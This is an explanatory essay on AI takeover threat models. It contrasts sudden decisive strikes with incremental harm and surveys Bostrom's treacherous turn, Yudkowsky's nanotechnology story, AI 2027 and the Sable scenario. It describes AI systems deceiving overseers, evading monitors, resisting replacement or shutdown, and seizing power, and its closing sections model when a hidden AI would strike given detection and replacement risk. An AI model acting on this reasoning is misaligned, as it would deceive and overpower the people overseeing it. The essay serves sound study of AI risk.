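# Could an AI Defeat Humanity in a Single Decisive Move? The Sudden-Strike Picture and the Case for Incremental Harm

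## What is meant by a single decisive move, and what is it contrasted with?

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have two main pictures of how AI systems could defeat humanity. In the first, a sufficiently capable system wins with a single decisive move, meaning one action or one tightly timed set of actions after which humans can no longer recover control or survive. No series of smaller attacks comes first for people to learn from. People usually compare this to checkmate, because a strong chess player can have a forced win while the weaker player still thinks the game is even. In the second picture, incremental harm, damage or loss of control builds up through many steps, such as accidents, failed attempts and a steady transfer of decisions to machines, none of them decisive alone.

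The worry about machines dominating people is much older than the technology. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) traces it from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, through the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Irving J. Good in the 1950s and 1960s, to Eliezer Yudkowsky's informal writing after 2000, whose ideas the philosopher Nick Bostrom then made systematic.

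A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more. A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over the human future against human wishes, whether or not anybody dies. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia as existential catastrophes alongside extinction, and stresses that none of these allows a second chance.

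The standard argument for why an AI system's goals might conflict with ours rests on two claims. The first is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any final goal, including one that leaves no room for people. The second is that resources, power and continued operation help with nearly every goal, so such a system could come into conflict with humans without malice.

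### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

In a 2025 article in *Philosophical Studies*, Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, framed the contrast in a way that several later papers have adopted. Under her decisive hypothesis, the existential risk from superintelligence comes from "abrupt large-scale events" that either wipe out humanity or reduce its potential beyond recovery. Under her accumulative hypothesis, the risk comes from "a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time". These weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which look minor individually but together may do irreversible damage.

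The decisive hypothesis is broader than the checkmate picture because it requires an abrupt event but no plan or concealment. A superintelligence that wrecked the biosphere as a side effect of an industrial project would fit the definition about as well as one that had plotted a massacre.

The accumulative hypothesis also involves a sudden ending, but the two cases differ in how much harm the last event could do on its own. In the decisive case it would destroy a healthy civilisation, while in the accumulative case it may be only a "modest perturbation" that a sturdier society would presumably absorb. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the final event would still be fatal without any of the earlier damage.

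Incremental harm doesn't need a final blow either. In a post on the meaning of existential risk, the research group Convergence Analysis quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who says there may be no "discrete point" at which people agree that the world has gone badly wrong. That ending is slower and vaguer than the one in Kasirzadeh's definition, but it could be just as permanent.

Kasirzadeh quotes Ord to show that the decisive view is the conventional one. In the quoted passages, Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", as opposed to a combination of events that is bad in sum, and he calls a true existential catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history". On its face, this excludes some kinds of accumulation by definition. But Ord doesn't say there that the event has to be quick. In passages from his book collected by Convergence Analysis, he discusses climate change,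 where the effects come long after the cause, and dates the catastrophe to the point of no return. That point could come quietly, at the end of a long slide or decades before the worst of the suffering. Ord's "decisive" seems closer to "irreversible" than to "sudden", so he supports the conventional view less strongly than Kasirzadeh thinks.

Her claim that the vocabulary generally leans toward sudden events is better supported. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe an existential risk as the chance of a terrible event and give an asteroid strike as their example. Still, the literature included slow catastrophes from early on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the slow loss of human influence to AI, cites Bostrom's 2002 taxonomy, which describes a "whimper" in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential, or even its core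 values, over what may be a relatively long time.

### One definition for both pictures

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares several candidate definitions, and one of them makes the relation between the two pictures exact. Let $V_1$ be the expected value of the future at some starting time, meaning the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its objective chance. Let $V_2$ be the expected value at a later time. Let $V_X$ be what the expected value at the starting time would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. An existential catastrophe occurs between the two times if

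$$V_1 - V_2 > \alpha\,(V_1 - V_X)$$

where $\alpha$ is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% and thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

The formula does not fix the length of the interval, which could be an afternoon or a century. Suppose $\alpha$ is 50% and, for simplicity, $V_X$ is zero. A strike that destroys 60% of the expected value in one day is an existential catastrophe by itself. Seven separate setbacks over several decades, each destroying a tenth of the remaining value, would leave about 48% of the original value. Together they also qualify as an existential catastrophe, although none destroys more than 10% of the original value.

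Expected value already includes likely future losses. If the first setback made the other six nearly certain, almost the entire drop in expected value would happen at that setback, however slight the visible damage. A process can therefore look incremental to the people living through it even if it had one decisive moment early on that nobody noticed.

Greaves leans towards a related definition that replaces objective chances with the probabilities an evaluator's evidence supports, partly because it is hard to say which level of scientific description should supply the chances. But the version with an interval is easier to use for slow processes, because it doesn't require picking out a single event first.

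### Growth, abruptness and visibility

People often conflate three questions about AI catastrophe: how fast AI capability grows, how abruptly the harm happens, and whether anyone sees it coming. An answer to one doesn't settle the others.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the reasoning of speakers in the AI-risk debate as chains from premise to conclusion. One chain starts from the premise that people will build advanced AI through a gradual, iterative process under human guidance, and concludes that a sudden, uncontrolled takeover by a superintelligence is unlikely. This infers the timing of harm from the pace of capability growth, even though capability could grow gradually and still lead to a sudden takeover. The inference might be sound if developers use the extra time to build safeguards that work, but that is a further claim and needs its own support.

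A similar blurring appears in research on "loss of control", a broader term for situations in which humans can no longer direct AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reviews how researchers use the term and, under the heading of speed, describes the decisive kind as a takeover that is both overt and quick. This mixes speed with visibility. In the checkmate picture, the preparation is hidden and the attack becomes overt only when it is too late to matter. The review also separates active loss of control, where an AI system works to undermine its overseers, from passive loss of control, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

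Usage in this field is unsettled. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) searched the AI literature for an agreed definition of loss of control that policymakers could use and found none. A further search through defence, aviation and nuclear safety didn't produce a definitive one either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the labels "decisive" and "accumulative" only to what it calls systemic risks, and classes mass unemployment and the concentration of power as accumulative. It discusses the treacherous turn in a separate chapter on misalignment, although most people would associate it with a decisive strike. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on humans once it expects to win.

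Speed of growth and abruptness of harm can combine in four ways, all of them coherent. The cases below summarize scenarios that AI safety researchers have proposed.

| | Sudden harm | Gradual harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast growth** (days to months) | One system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and strikes before anyone can respond. | Several systems become superintelligent within months and come to run industry; over time they use up the farmland and water that people need. |
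| **Slow growth** (years or more) | Misaligned AI systems spread through society over years and behave well, then seize control during a war or a major cyberattack. | AI replaces human labour and judgement piece by piece, until people can no longer steer the economy or the state. |

The two cases in which growth and harm have different tempos deserve more explanation, since they are the ones that careless arguments leave out.

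Fast growth with gradual harm can look beneficial at first. In one such scenario, the first year brings an economic boom, with free housing and food for a large part of humanity. By the second year, people depend on the machine economy and the factories are too well defended for anyone to shut them down, so the point of no return comes well before the worst of the harm. Deaths come later, as the systems deplete resources that humans need but machines don't.

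If AI improves slowly but the harm comes suddenly, the years of good behaviour help make the takeover possible. Misbehaving early would give humans a reason to switch an AI system off, so it has reason to obey until it has enough influence to resist. A war or a disaster then gives it the chance to take over. The takeover could shock the public even though they had watched AI improve year after year, perhaps with excellent measurements of its progress.

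*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a case where growth and harm are both slow. Capable AI comes into wide use and displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. The paper classes this risk as unintentional. It also explains that early prevention would be difficult because people want the capability that starts the process, so most of the effort would have to go into managing its effects on society.

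All four combinations are coherent, but they may not be equally likely. A fast takeoff leaves less time for slow harm to develop before some system is strong enough to strike, and a slow one gives humans more opportunities to notice trouble and correct it. These are only tendencies, so we can't predict how the harm would arrive from takeoff speed alone.

Any kind of catastrophe in the table could be visible or hidden. People might see a sudden attack coming and fail to prevent it, for instance because rival companies or governments can't agree to stop. They might also miss a catastrophe that has already happened. In a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement forms with reasonable hopes of overthrowing it. Everyone can see the takeover, but only the dictators' inner circle knows that powerful AI technology has made the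 regime permanent. Greaves's intuition is that the existential catastrophe occurs when the dictatorship takes power, and that a later discovery of the lock-in would only be evidence of it.

The checkmate picture combines abrupt harm with a failure to see it in time. A fast takeoff would make this combination easier to bring about, but the picture doesn't logically require one.

### Extinction, disempowerment and domination

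The word "defeat" tends to obscure how bad the outcome is and who is in charge afterwards. Extinction means no humans remain, while disempowerment means humans remain but have lost control over their future. A takeover always involves disempowerment and may also lead to extinction.

Writers on existential risk have reasons not to define the worst outcomes by extinction alone. Greaves points out that humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it is premature. Such a definition also leaves out outcomes that seem similarly bad, such as a permanent fall to subsistence living after a nuclear war, or a global tyranny that never ends. Humanity's survival would therefore be weak evidence that a conflict with AI had gone well.

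Greaves adds that, from an impartial point of view, the replacement of humans by another species or by AI need not be a catastrophe if the successors are intelligent and sentient, or create beings with good lives. A takeover as defined above would still be a defeat for the humans who opposed it, but whether it was also an existential catastrophe would depend on what the AI systems did with the future and on whose welfare counts, which is contested.

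World domination is harder to achieve than destruction. Suppose an AI system releases an engineered disease that kills nearly everyone, and the computers it runs on shut down a few weeks later because nobody is left to operate the power stations. The system never had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, since it could not have ruled the world, and no takeover occurred. This would still be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could not rebuild; otherwise, it would belong to the wider class of global catastrophes, which Convergence Analysis distinguishes from existential ones.

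An objection to one of these outcomes may therefore not rule out the other. To dominate the world, an AI system would have to defeat humanity and then keep its own hardware supplied and repaired without human help. If it could not maintain its hardware alone, that would be a serious objection to a takeover by force but a weaker one to destruction, which requires only that the attack succeed. A system that depends on human workers would still have a reason to keep them alive, unless its goal doesn't require its own survival or it misjudges how much it needs them.

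## What examples of such a move have been given?

To keep running after killing humanity, an AI system would have to replace the people who run the power stations and chip factories. In the oldest of the well-known takeover stories, it does this with molecular nanotechnology, proposed machines that build objects, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. The story appears in Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in the Oxford University Press collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A very fast AI works out how proteins fold, then uses ordinary mail-order laboratory services and an unwitting human helper to get a first, primitive set of molecular machines. These build better machines, which build better ones in turn, until the AI has mature nanotechnology.

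Yudkowsky guessed that this would take about a week from the protein-folding step. He imagined a system that thinks a million times faster than a person, so a week would give it about 19,000 years of thought. He said he had made up the route himself and might find a better one with that much time to think. The story stops once the AI has the technology, before any attack.

Eliezer Yudkowsky described such an attack in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities or better, will kill everyone. In the second item, tiny self-copying machines spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bodies and strike on a timer. Losing to such a system, he writes, looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling dead "within the same second". In context, this is a claim about how deadly the defeat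 would be rather than a forecast of its timing, and Yudkowsky gives no schedule for what happens before the timer goes off.

The story depends on several assumptions. Such machines must be physically possible, which is disputed, and the AI must be able to design them with little or no trial and error. It must have some channel to the outside world and find a person it can pay or persuade. The order must also go unscreened, and the machines must multiply unnoticed. Yudkowsky remarks that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and that he hears this less often since AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold 2 does weaken that objection, but knowing how proteins fold is only the first step of the story.

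In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave the plot a more general form. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of online reading-group notes on the book, summarizes its four phases:

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI takes over most of the work of improving itself, which leads to an explosive growth in its intelligence.
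3. **Covert preparation.** The AI makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes from human control if it needs to.
4. **Overt implementation.** The AI carries out its plan in the open, perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition.

The machine doesn't have to look formidable at the start. In Bostrom's illustration, as retold in Wikipedia's article *Nick Bostrom*, the machine starts with general intelligence far below human level, although it is very good at mathematics.

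The fourth phase succeeds because of six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The argument depends mostly on this demanding condition, because a system that can out-plan and out-hack everyone else put together has nearly won before the fourth phase begins. The main dispute is therefore over whether the second phase could produce such a system. Bostrom thinks one narrow skill could be enough to start with, because an AI that is very good at AI research could build its other skills itself.

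In his review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence would bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom points to the small increase in brain size that gave humans control of the planet. Davis replies that the much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. He asks whether a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, since the elephant has a far bigger brain but doesn't rule over mice. This is a good objection to inferring power from intelligence, but it doesn't apply to the four phases themselves, which assume that the AI already has the superpowers.

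### Two long campaigns

The two most detailed stories date from 2025, and in both the AI needs years to win. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is told month by month and has two endings. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI system, Agent-4, that does much of the company's research and secretly works against its overseers. OpenBrain's safety researchers find circumstantial evidence of this in the autumn of 2027, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using the system.

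Agent-4, running as 300,000 copies at 60 times human speed, designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By December, Agent-5 is advising senior officials. It could plausibly launch a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it limits itself to lobbying, favours and good advice. In 2028 it reaches an understanding with China's leading AI. Each system warns its own country's military about the other side's new weapons, and both countries hand over factories and waive regulations. By the end of that year, the factories are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace both systems with a joint successor, which secretly serves the goals of the AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 this successor releases biological weapons that spread silently until it triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones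 kill the survivors.

In AI 2027, the hidden campaign lasts more than two and a half years and the killing takes hours, after a period of silent infection of unspecified length. But the killing isn't the decisive move. AI 2027 says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Nothing dramatic happens that month, when the economy is booming and politics has become friendlier. By late 2029 everyone knows that the machines could overpower them, and the attack comes months later. So one of the most widely discussed takeover stories mostly describes people losing control incrementally before they are killed.

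*AI 2027* depends on many assumptions. In its scenario, AI automates AI research within a couple of years, and one company stays three to nine months ahead of the others. Weaker AI systems fail to supervise a stronger one. Fear of China keeps the American government from stopping, and when the Chinese system sees what its rival is doing, it makes a deal instead of raising the alarm. A robot economy doubles in about a year or less. The scenario deliberately does not assume that a superintelligence could talk anybody into anything, though people often attribute that assumption to such stories. According to *AI 2027*, the plot would still make sense if Agent-5, its superintelligence, were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

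The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops the assumption that one company is well ahead. Several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, so the scenario gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only one month behind. A hidden campaign is harder to run there because an AI system has to deceive its rivals as well as its overseers, or else make a deal with them, as Agent-5 does.

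Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The middle part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, which SuperSummary's study guide retells chapter by chapter. A company called Galvanic runs Sable for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs (AI chips) to solve hard mathematical problems. During the night, Sable's reasoning drifts into a form that Galvanic's monitors can't recognise. It also arranges its reasoning so that the next round of training will pass its plan on to every later copy. Days later, Galvanic's corporate customers are running Sable on their own networks, and the copies start to coordinate.

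They steal the file that contains the model and set up a secret base of 2,000 GPUs. For two months they gather money and helpers. Three months after that, rival AI projects become Sable's main concern, and it starts to sabotage them. Sable still needs people to keep its machines running, so killing everyone would be a mistake. Instead, it engineers a contagious disease that later gives its victims cancer. The world comes to depend on a smaller version of Sable to design a cure for each patient, which lets Sable choose whom to save. Within six months a tenth of humanity is dead, and robots begin to fill the empty jobs.

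Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself. It becomes a superintelligence and develops molecular nanotechnology in about a week. Humanity then dies, probably because the superintelligence kills people deliberately, though possibly as a side effect of industry that overheats the planet.

This story fits the checkmate picture worse than any of the others. Only the first several months pass quietly. An open catastrophe follows for roughly two and a half years and kills hundreds of millions of people. People do everything they can to fight it, but they misunderstand its cause, and nobody learns the right lesson in time. The authorities arrest a researcher for the outbreak.

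*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also gives Sable some abilities that today's models lack. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes to a video version of the story, these include reasoning in long strings of numbers instead of words and working as one mind across all 200,000 GPUs. The video leaves out both because its makers wanted to show that a risky scenario doesn't need a breakthrough in design, and that stronger versions of existing models might be enough. The plot does hold together without those abilities, but the video can't show that such a model would be capable of everything else Sable does.

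Like *AI 2027*, the story has a single system in the lead. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they wrote about only one AI as smart as Sable partly because this is realistic. They also say that they made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge.

### How long the preparation and the strike last

| Story | Preparation | Strike | How the AI replaces human industry |
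|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | About a week after the AI solves protein folding | None described | Molecular machines |
| *AGI Ruin*, 2022 | No schedule given | Everyone at once, on a timer | Molecular machines |
| Bostrom's four phases, 2014 | A covert phase of no stated length | An open phase of no stated length | Left open |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | More than two and a half years | Hours, after a silent infection | Robot factories, built with human permission |
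| Sable, 2025 | At least five months in secret, then roughly two and a half years of plague | No stated length | Surviving workers and robots, then molecular machines |

In all of these stories the final blow comes at the end of a campaign, and even the quickest campaigns are long when measured in machine thought. Yudkowsky's week contains about 19,000 years of it. Sable's single night of thought would take a person 14,000 years, by the book's own estimate, and in *AI 2027* a century passes for the Agent-5 collective during the first half of 2028. The victims experience a single move, but for the attacker it is the last and perhaps the easiest part of a very long plan.

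How long a takeover takes seems to depend mainly on how the AI frees itself from human industry. Molecular machines would free it in days or weeks, without anyone's consent. Robots take years, and until there are enough of them the AI needs people to build its factories, approve its permits and keep the power on. If fast nanotechnology turns out to be impossible, takeover scenarios can still be plausible, but they take longer and include more steps at which somebody could notice or refuse. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-4 gets caught, and the two endings diverge at the committee vote. A sudden takeover with no visible run-up therefore depends on nanotechnology much more than the general claim that AI could defeat humanity does.

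### What an example is meant to prove

Yudkowsky doesn't offer his nanotechnology story as a forecast. In *AGI Ruin* he calls it a "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone. The idea is that if a human can think of a plan that would work, a much smarter system can do at least as well. Let $P$ be the set of plans the AI could find and carry out, and let $s(p)$ be the chance that plan $p$ succeeds. An AI that chooses well picks the best plan available, so for any plan $p^*$ in that set,

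$$\max_{p \in P} s(p) \geq s(p^*)$$

Finding a flaw in the example therefore doesn't show that humanity would survive, because the AI might have a better plan. Yudkowsky's critics sometimes miss this. But if $p^*$ can't work, then $s(p^*)$ is zero, and the inequality shows only that the AI's chance of success is at least zero. The example then no longer supports the conclusion, which must rest on a general belief that very intelligent systems will find a plan that works. Yudkowsky seems to accept that feasibility matters, since he says he uses nanotechnology because people have analysed in some detail what it could physically achieve.

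In the same list, the story also supports his argument about the "first critical try", his term for the first time anyone runs a system able to kill everyone. He says we can learn a lot from weaker systems, but after a fatal failure nobody is left to correct the error and try again. The details of the attack hardly matter to this argument, since any weapon that left no survivors would support it equally well.

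Yudkowsky and Soares treat Sable in much the same way. SuperSummary reports that in the coda to the story they call the details illustrations and present only the ending as a real prediction. They compare it to playing against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, where you can predict that you will lose without knowing which moves it will make. The general point about moves and outcomes is fair, but our confidence in Stockfish comes from having watched chess programs win an enormous number of games. Nobody has a record like that for AI systems against civilisations, so they have to argue for the ending on other grounds.

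They also say they slowed the plot down. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, an answer on the book's website, they describe the scenario as "especially slow and comprehensible" among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped from the night of the test almost straight to superintelligence. They consider this faster version entirely plausible but thought readers would find it less believable. The three years of preparation are partly a concession to the audience, so we shouldn't take them as evidence that the authors now expect a slow takeover.

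In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that each of the technologies at the end of their book is speculative. They find it easier to predict that a superintelligence would push its technology close to the limits of physics than to predict how it would get there.

All the stories assume a world about as poorly defended as today's. Some critics reject this assumption because they expect nanotechnology to arrive in increments and spread widely, giving people defences before any AI could use a mature version against them. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the title question with "We can hope so." They say compulsory checks at DNA synthesis laboratories and much stronger internet security might help, but they think extra time is valuable only if humanity uses it to change course. The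 two sides disagree more about whether anyone will build defences than about which defences are possible.

*AI 2027* aims instead for "predictive accuracy" and presents its story as a best guess, prepared with about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It too compares the task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, but it describes the moves anyway, because a story which merely asserted that the AI would find some way to win would have lost much of its value. Critics can hold it to these details in a way that they can't with a lower bound. When it was published, 2027 was its single most likely date, though the median estimates were somewhat later. It also says that AI's progress from research engineer to better than any human could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than it describes.

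### The missing middle

Some stories don't describe any specific move. One, in the introduction to AI risk by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ends with the sentence "But one day, every single person in the world suddenly dies." A reader complained online that this skips all the intermediate steps. He compared it to the video game *Universal Paperclips*, which does show an AI winning people's trust but reduces the seizure of power to an order to "release the hypnodrones". He said other writers had filled in the details better, including Holden Karnofsky in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*.

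The introduction's author replied that this story was about a fast takeoff, in which we should expect a sudden takeover. He said that any guess about the technology would make the story less likely to be true and would almost certainly be wrong. He considered slower scenarios like Karnofsky's far more likely, but had included the sudden one because a significant fraction of people who work on AI safety expect it. One of those people, an AI researcher, partly agreed with the reader, saying that no particular version will be right but a writer can still offer some guesses as illustrations.

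The reply is correct about probability. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones did. The whole story has about a 33% chance, and a sixth step would lower it further. The chance that some route will work can be much higher than the chance that any particular one will. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance, there is about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

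But the reader was asking for a reason to think that any route exists, and a story that leaves out the attack can't provide one, however probable its author believes the ending to be. The routes in the published stories also aren't independent, because nearly all of them require the AI to get past its overseers undetected and then learn to do without human workers. If either step is much harder than the writers assume, most of the routes fail.

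## Why would an AI strike once instead of in small steps?

An AI system that attacks people openly gives them a reason to switch it off. If the system can foresee this, it has a reason to do nothing hostile until it expects to win, and then to leave nobody able to respond. This is the main strategic argument for a single strike, and it applies whatever weapon the system uses. But the argument depends on what the system expects to happen while it waits, which varies a lot with how developers treat their models.

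### The treacherous turn

Bostrom named this behaviour the treacherous turn in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*. In a passage also available as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years in which driverless trucks and military drones cause occasional deaths. Engineers make the systems smarter, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a far more general system in a closed environment, finds that it behaves better as it gets smarter, and lets it out. The trend was real, but it reverses once the AI is strong enough to get its way by force, and the AI then strikes "without warning or provocation".

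*Treacherous Turn*, a short post on the Alignment Forum, explains the reversal with two thresholds. One is the point at which an agent can take what it wants. Until then, it does best by trading and coordinating with others. The other is the point at which it can stop its operators from shutting it down or changing its goals. Before reaching that point, it may want to look friendly. An agent may cross the two thresholds at different times. An AI that had hidden copies of itself around the internet might be safe from shutdown long before it could defeat an army, and until it could, it would still have reason to trade.

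The AI doesn't have to plan a betrayal from the start. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time it does this best by giving helpful answers and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It goes ahead if nobody can stop it, and otherwise it may hide the idea until nobody can.

In another of Bostrom's variants, the AI may accept termination because it expects its programmers to replace it with a system that has a similar goal. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who study the failure trust the next system more.

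If a trustworthy AI and a patient hostile one behave identically while they are weak, good behaviour at that stage is no evidence for either, so the hypothesis is hard to test by watching what a system does. But the hostile system would have to be very good at concealment to behave identically, and whether training would remove such systems is a separate, empirical question.

### Why the attack would be total

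The treacherous turn explains why an AI would stay quiet before attacking, but its first attack could in principle be small. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that a small attack would be a poor choice. If an AI killed only the chief executive who tried to shut it down, it would face reprisals from a much broader coalition of people. Under current law an AI is its owner's property, and the police and the government would help an owner whose system resisted deletion. The AI therefore has to consider everyone who might come to the owner's aid, possibly all of humanity. A limited attack would warn them and leave them able to hit back.

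Salib and Goldstein compare the case for maximum aggression to the logic of nuclear first strikes. They note that the case weakens if the other side couldn't credibly threaten a devastating counterattack. It also weakens if people blame somebody else for the attack. An AI could cause a blackout that looked like an accident, or commit a theft that looked like the work of criminals, without provoking reprisals against itself. So the argument rules out only small hostile acts that people would trace to the AI, not all small harmful acts.

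### How the risk of exposure adds up

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates the danger of proceeding in steps. Suppose that an AI needs $n$ hostile steps to win, and that people detect each one independently with chance $d$. The chance that every step stays hidden is

$$(1-d)^n$$

If the risk of detection at each step, $d$, is 5%, the AI has only a 36% chance of staying hidden over twenty steps, compared with 95% for a single step. To have a 90% chance over twenty steps, it would have to cut the risk per step to about 0.5%.

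Preparing for a single strike also takes steps that people can detect, which weakens this case for striking once. Sable, for instance, has to steal files, raise money and recruit helpers before it can attack. An AI that takes a hundred quiet steps, each with a 1% risk of detection, has a 37% chance of staying hidden, hardly better than if it took twenty hostile steps at 5% each. Preparation is probably much harder to spot than an attack, since renting computers looks like ordinary business, but an AI that wants to win completely in one strike also has more to prepare.

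The result also depends on the assumption that the risk of detection at each step is independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the monitors can't detect anything this AI does, and otherwise they have a 10% chance of catching each step. The average risk per step is still 5%, but the chance of getting through all twenty undetected rises from 36% to 56%. People also don't always act on what they find, as the committee vote in *AI 2027* illustrates. If each detection has only a 50% chance of leading to a shutdown, the AI in the original example has a 60% chance of completing all twenty steps.

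### When a strike is worth attempting

These calculations assume that the AI wants to attack. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) defended the more basic claim that very capable agents with the wrong objectives would plausibly have reasons to seek power over humans. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, treats Carlsmith's argument as a leading case for AI risk and labels one of its premises "Power Seeking".

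In a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith says that some of his earlier work left this idea too vague. An AI with some reason to seek power will go rogue only if it also prefers its best "rogue" option to its best option within the rules. He asks how much the AI wants the power it would gain, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way, how bad it would find failure, and how satisfied it would be if it followed the rules. In his example, an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system might refuse because she thinks theft is wrong, fears prison, or likes her job.

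We can illustrate part of this with one inequality. Let success be worth 1 to the AI, failure 0, and continued cooperation $v$. If the chance of success is $p$, a strike pays only when

$$p > v$$

If an AI values ruling the world at 1, a failed strike at 0 and continued cooperation at $v$, it gains by striking only when its chance of success, $p$, is greater than $v$. An AI with a $v$ of 0.7 would turn down a 60% chance of ruling the world. One that expects its owner to delete it next week has a $v$ close to zero, so it might gamble on a 2% chance. If failure is instead worth $-f$, striking is worthwhile only when $p > (v+f)/(1+f)$. With $v$ and $f$ both at 0.5, the required chance of success rises from 50% to 67%.

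Threats of punishment do little to deter an AI that already expects deletion. Salib and Goldstein make this point about legal penalties, and it also applies to the inequality. If good behaviour and a failed attack both end in deletion, the AI loses nothing by attacking.

Carlsmith argues that much of the older literature avoided this comparison by imagining a superintelligence that could take over easily and by many routes. For such a system $p$ is close to 1, so it needn't worry about failure, and if it objects to one route, it can take another. Even a slight preference for ruling the world over the best alternative is then enough reason to try. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would be in this position after a very fast takeoff, but he doesn't think it's obvious. Without that advantage, much more argument is needed to get from "power would be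 useful" to "the AI will try to seize it."

An AI that plans a treacherous turn must also be patient. It must care about results that come after both the wait and the takeover, and it must still be following the same plan when its chance arrives. Carlsmith's conditions include a long enough time horizon. In his example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no time to steal computing power, even if that would help. He sees no strong commercial case for AIs with unlimited time horizons, but he expects people to want systems that can manage a pension or help a company grow over five years, and those need at least some patience.

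The AI could also misjudge its chances, striking too early if it is overconfident or perhaps never striking if it is overcautious. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of this analysis, assumes that the AI estimates its chances reasonably well.

### Replacement, rivals and the cost of waiting

Now suppose the AI could strike today with a chance of success $p_0$, or later with a better chance $p_1$. Let $h$ be the chance that people replace or correct it in the meantime. Leaving aside anything it gains from cooperation, waiting pays when

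$$(1-h)\,p_1 > p_0$$

Suppose a strike has a 30% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance later. The break-even value of $h$, the risk that the AI is replaced while it waits, is then 50%. If the wait lasts a year, the AI has better odds striking now if its monthly risk of replacement is above about 5.6%.

Developers routinely replace their models. Salib and Goldstein add that developers have a strong incentive to replace even a partly misaligned model, because a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than one with an 80% overlap. An AI that expects to be replaced soon therefore has reason to act early, even with a weak chance of success, rather than wait. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, about seven in ten would fail, and people would probably notice some of them. This is nearly the opposite of the checkmate picture, though both assume that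 the AI acts strategically.

Bostrom's self-sacrificing AI complicates this. Let $s$ be the chance that a replacement shares the old system's goals and inherits its prospects. Waiting now pays when

$$\bigl(1-h(1-s)\bigr)\,p_1 > p_0$$

With the same numbers, an AI that is certain to be replaced would still wait if $s$ were above 50%. So replacement gives an AI reason to hurry only if the new model is likely to have a different goal. If a company fixes bugs but reproduces the same hidden goal in every version, the AI has little reason to hurry.

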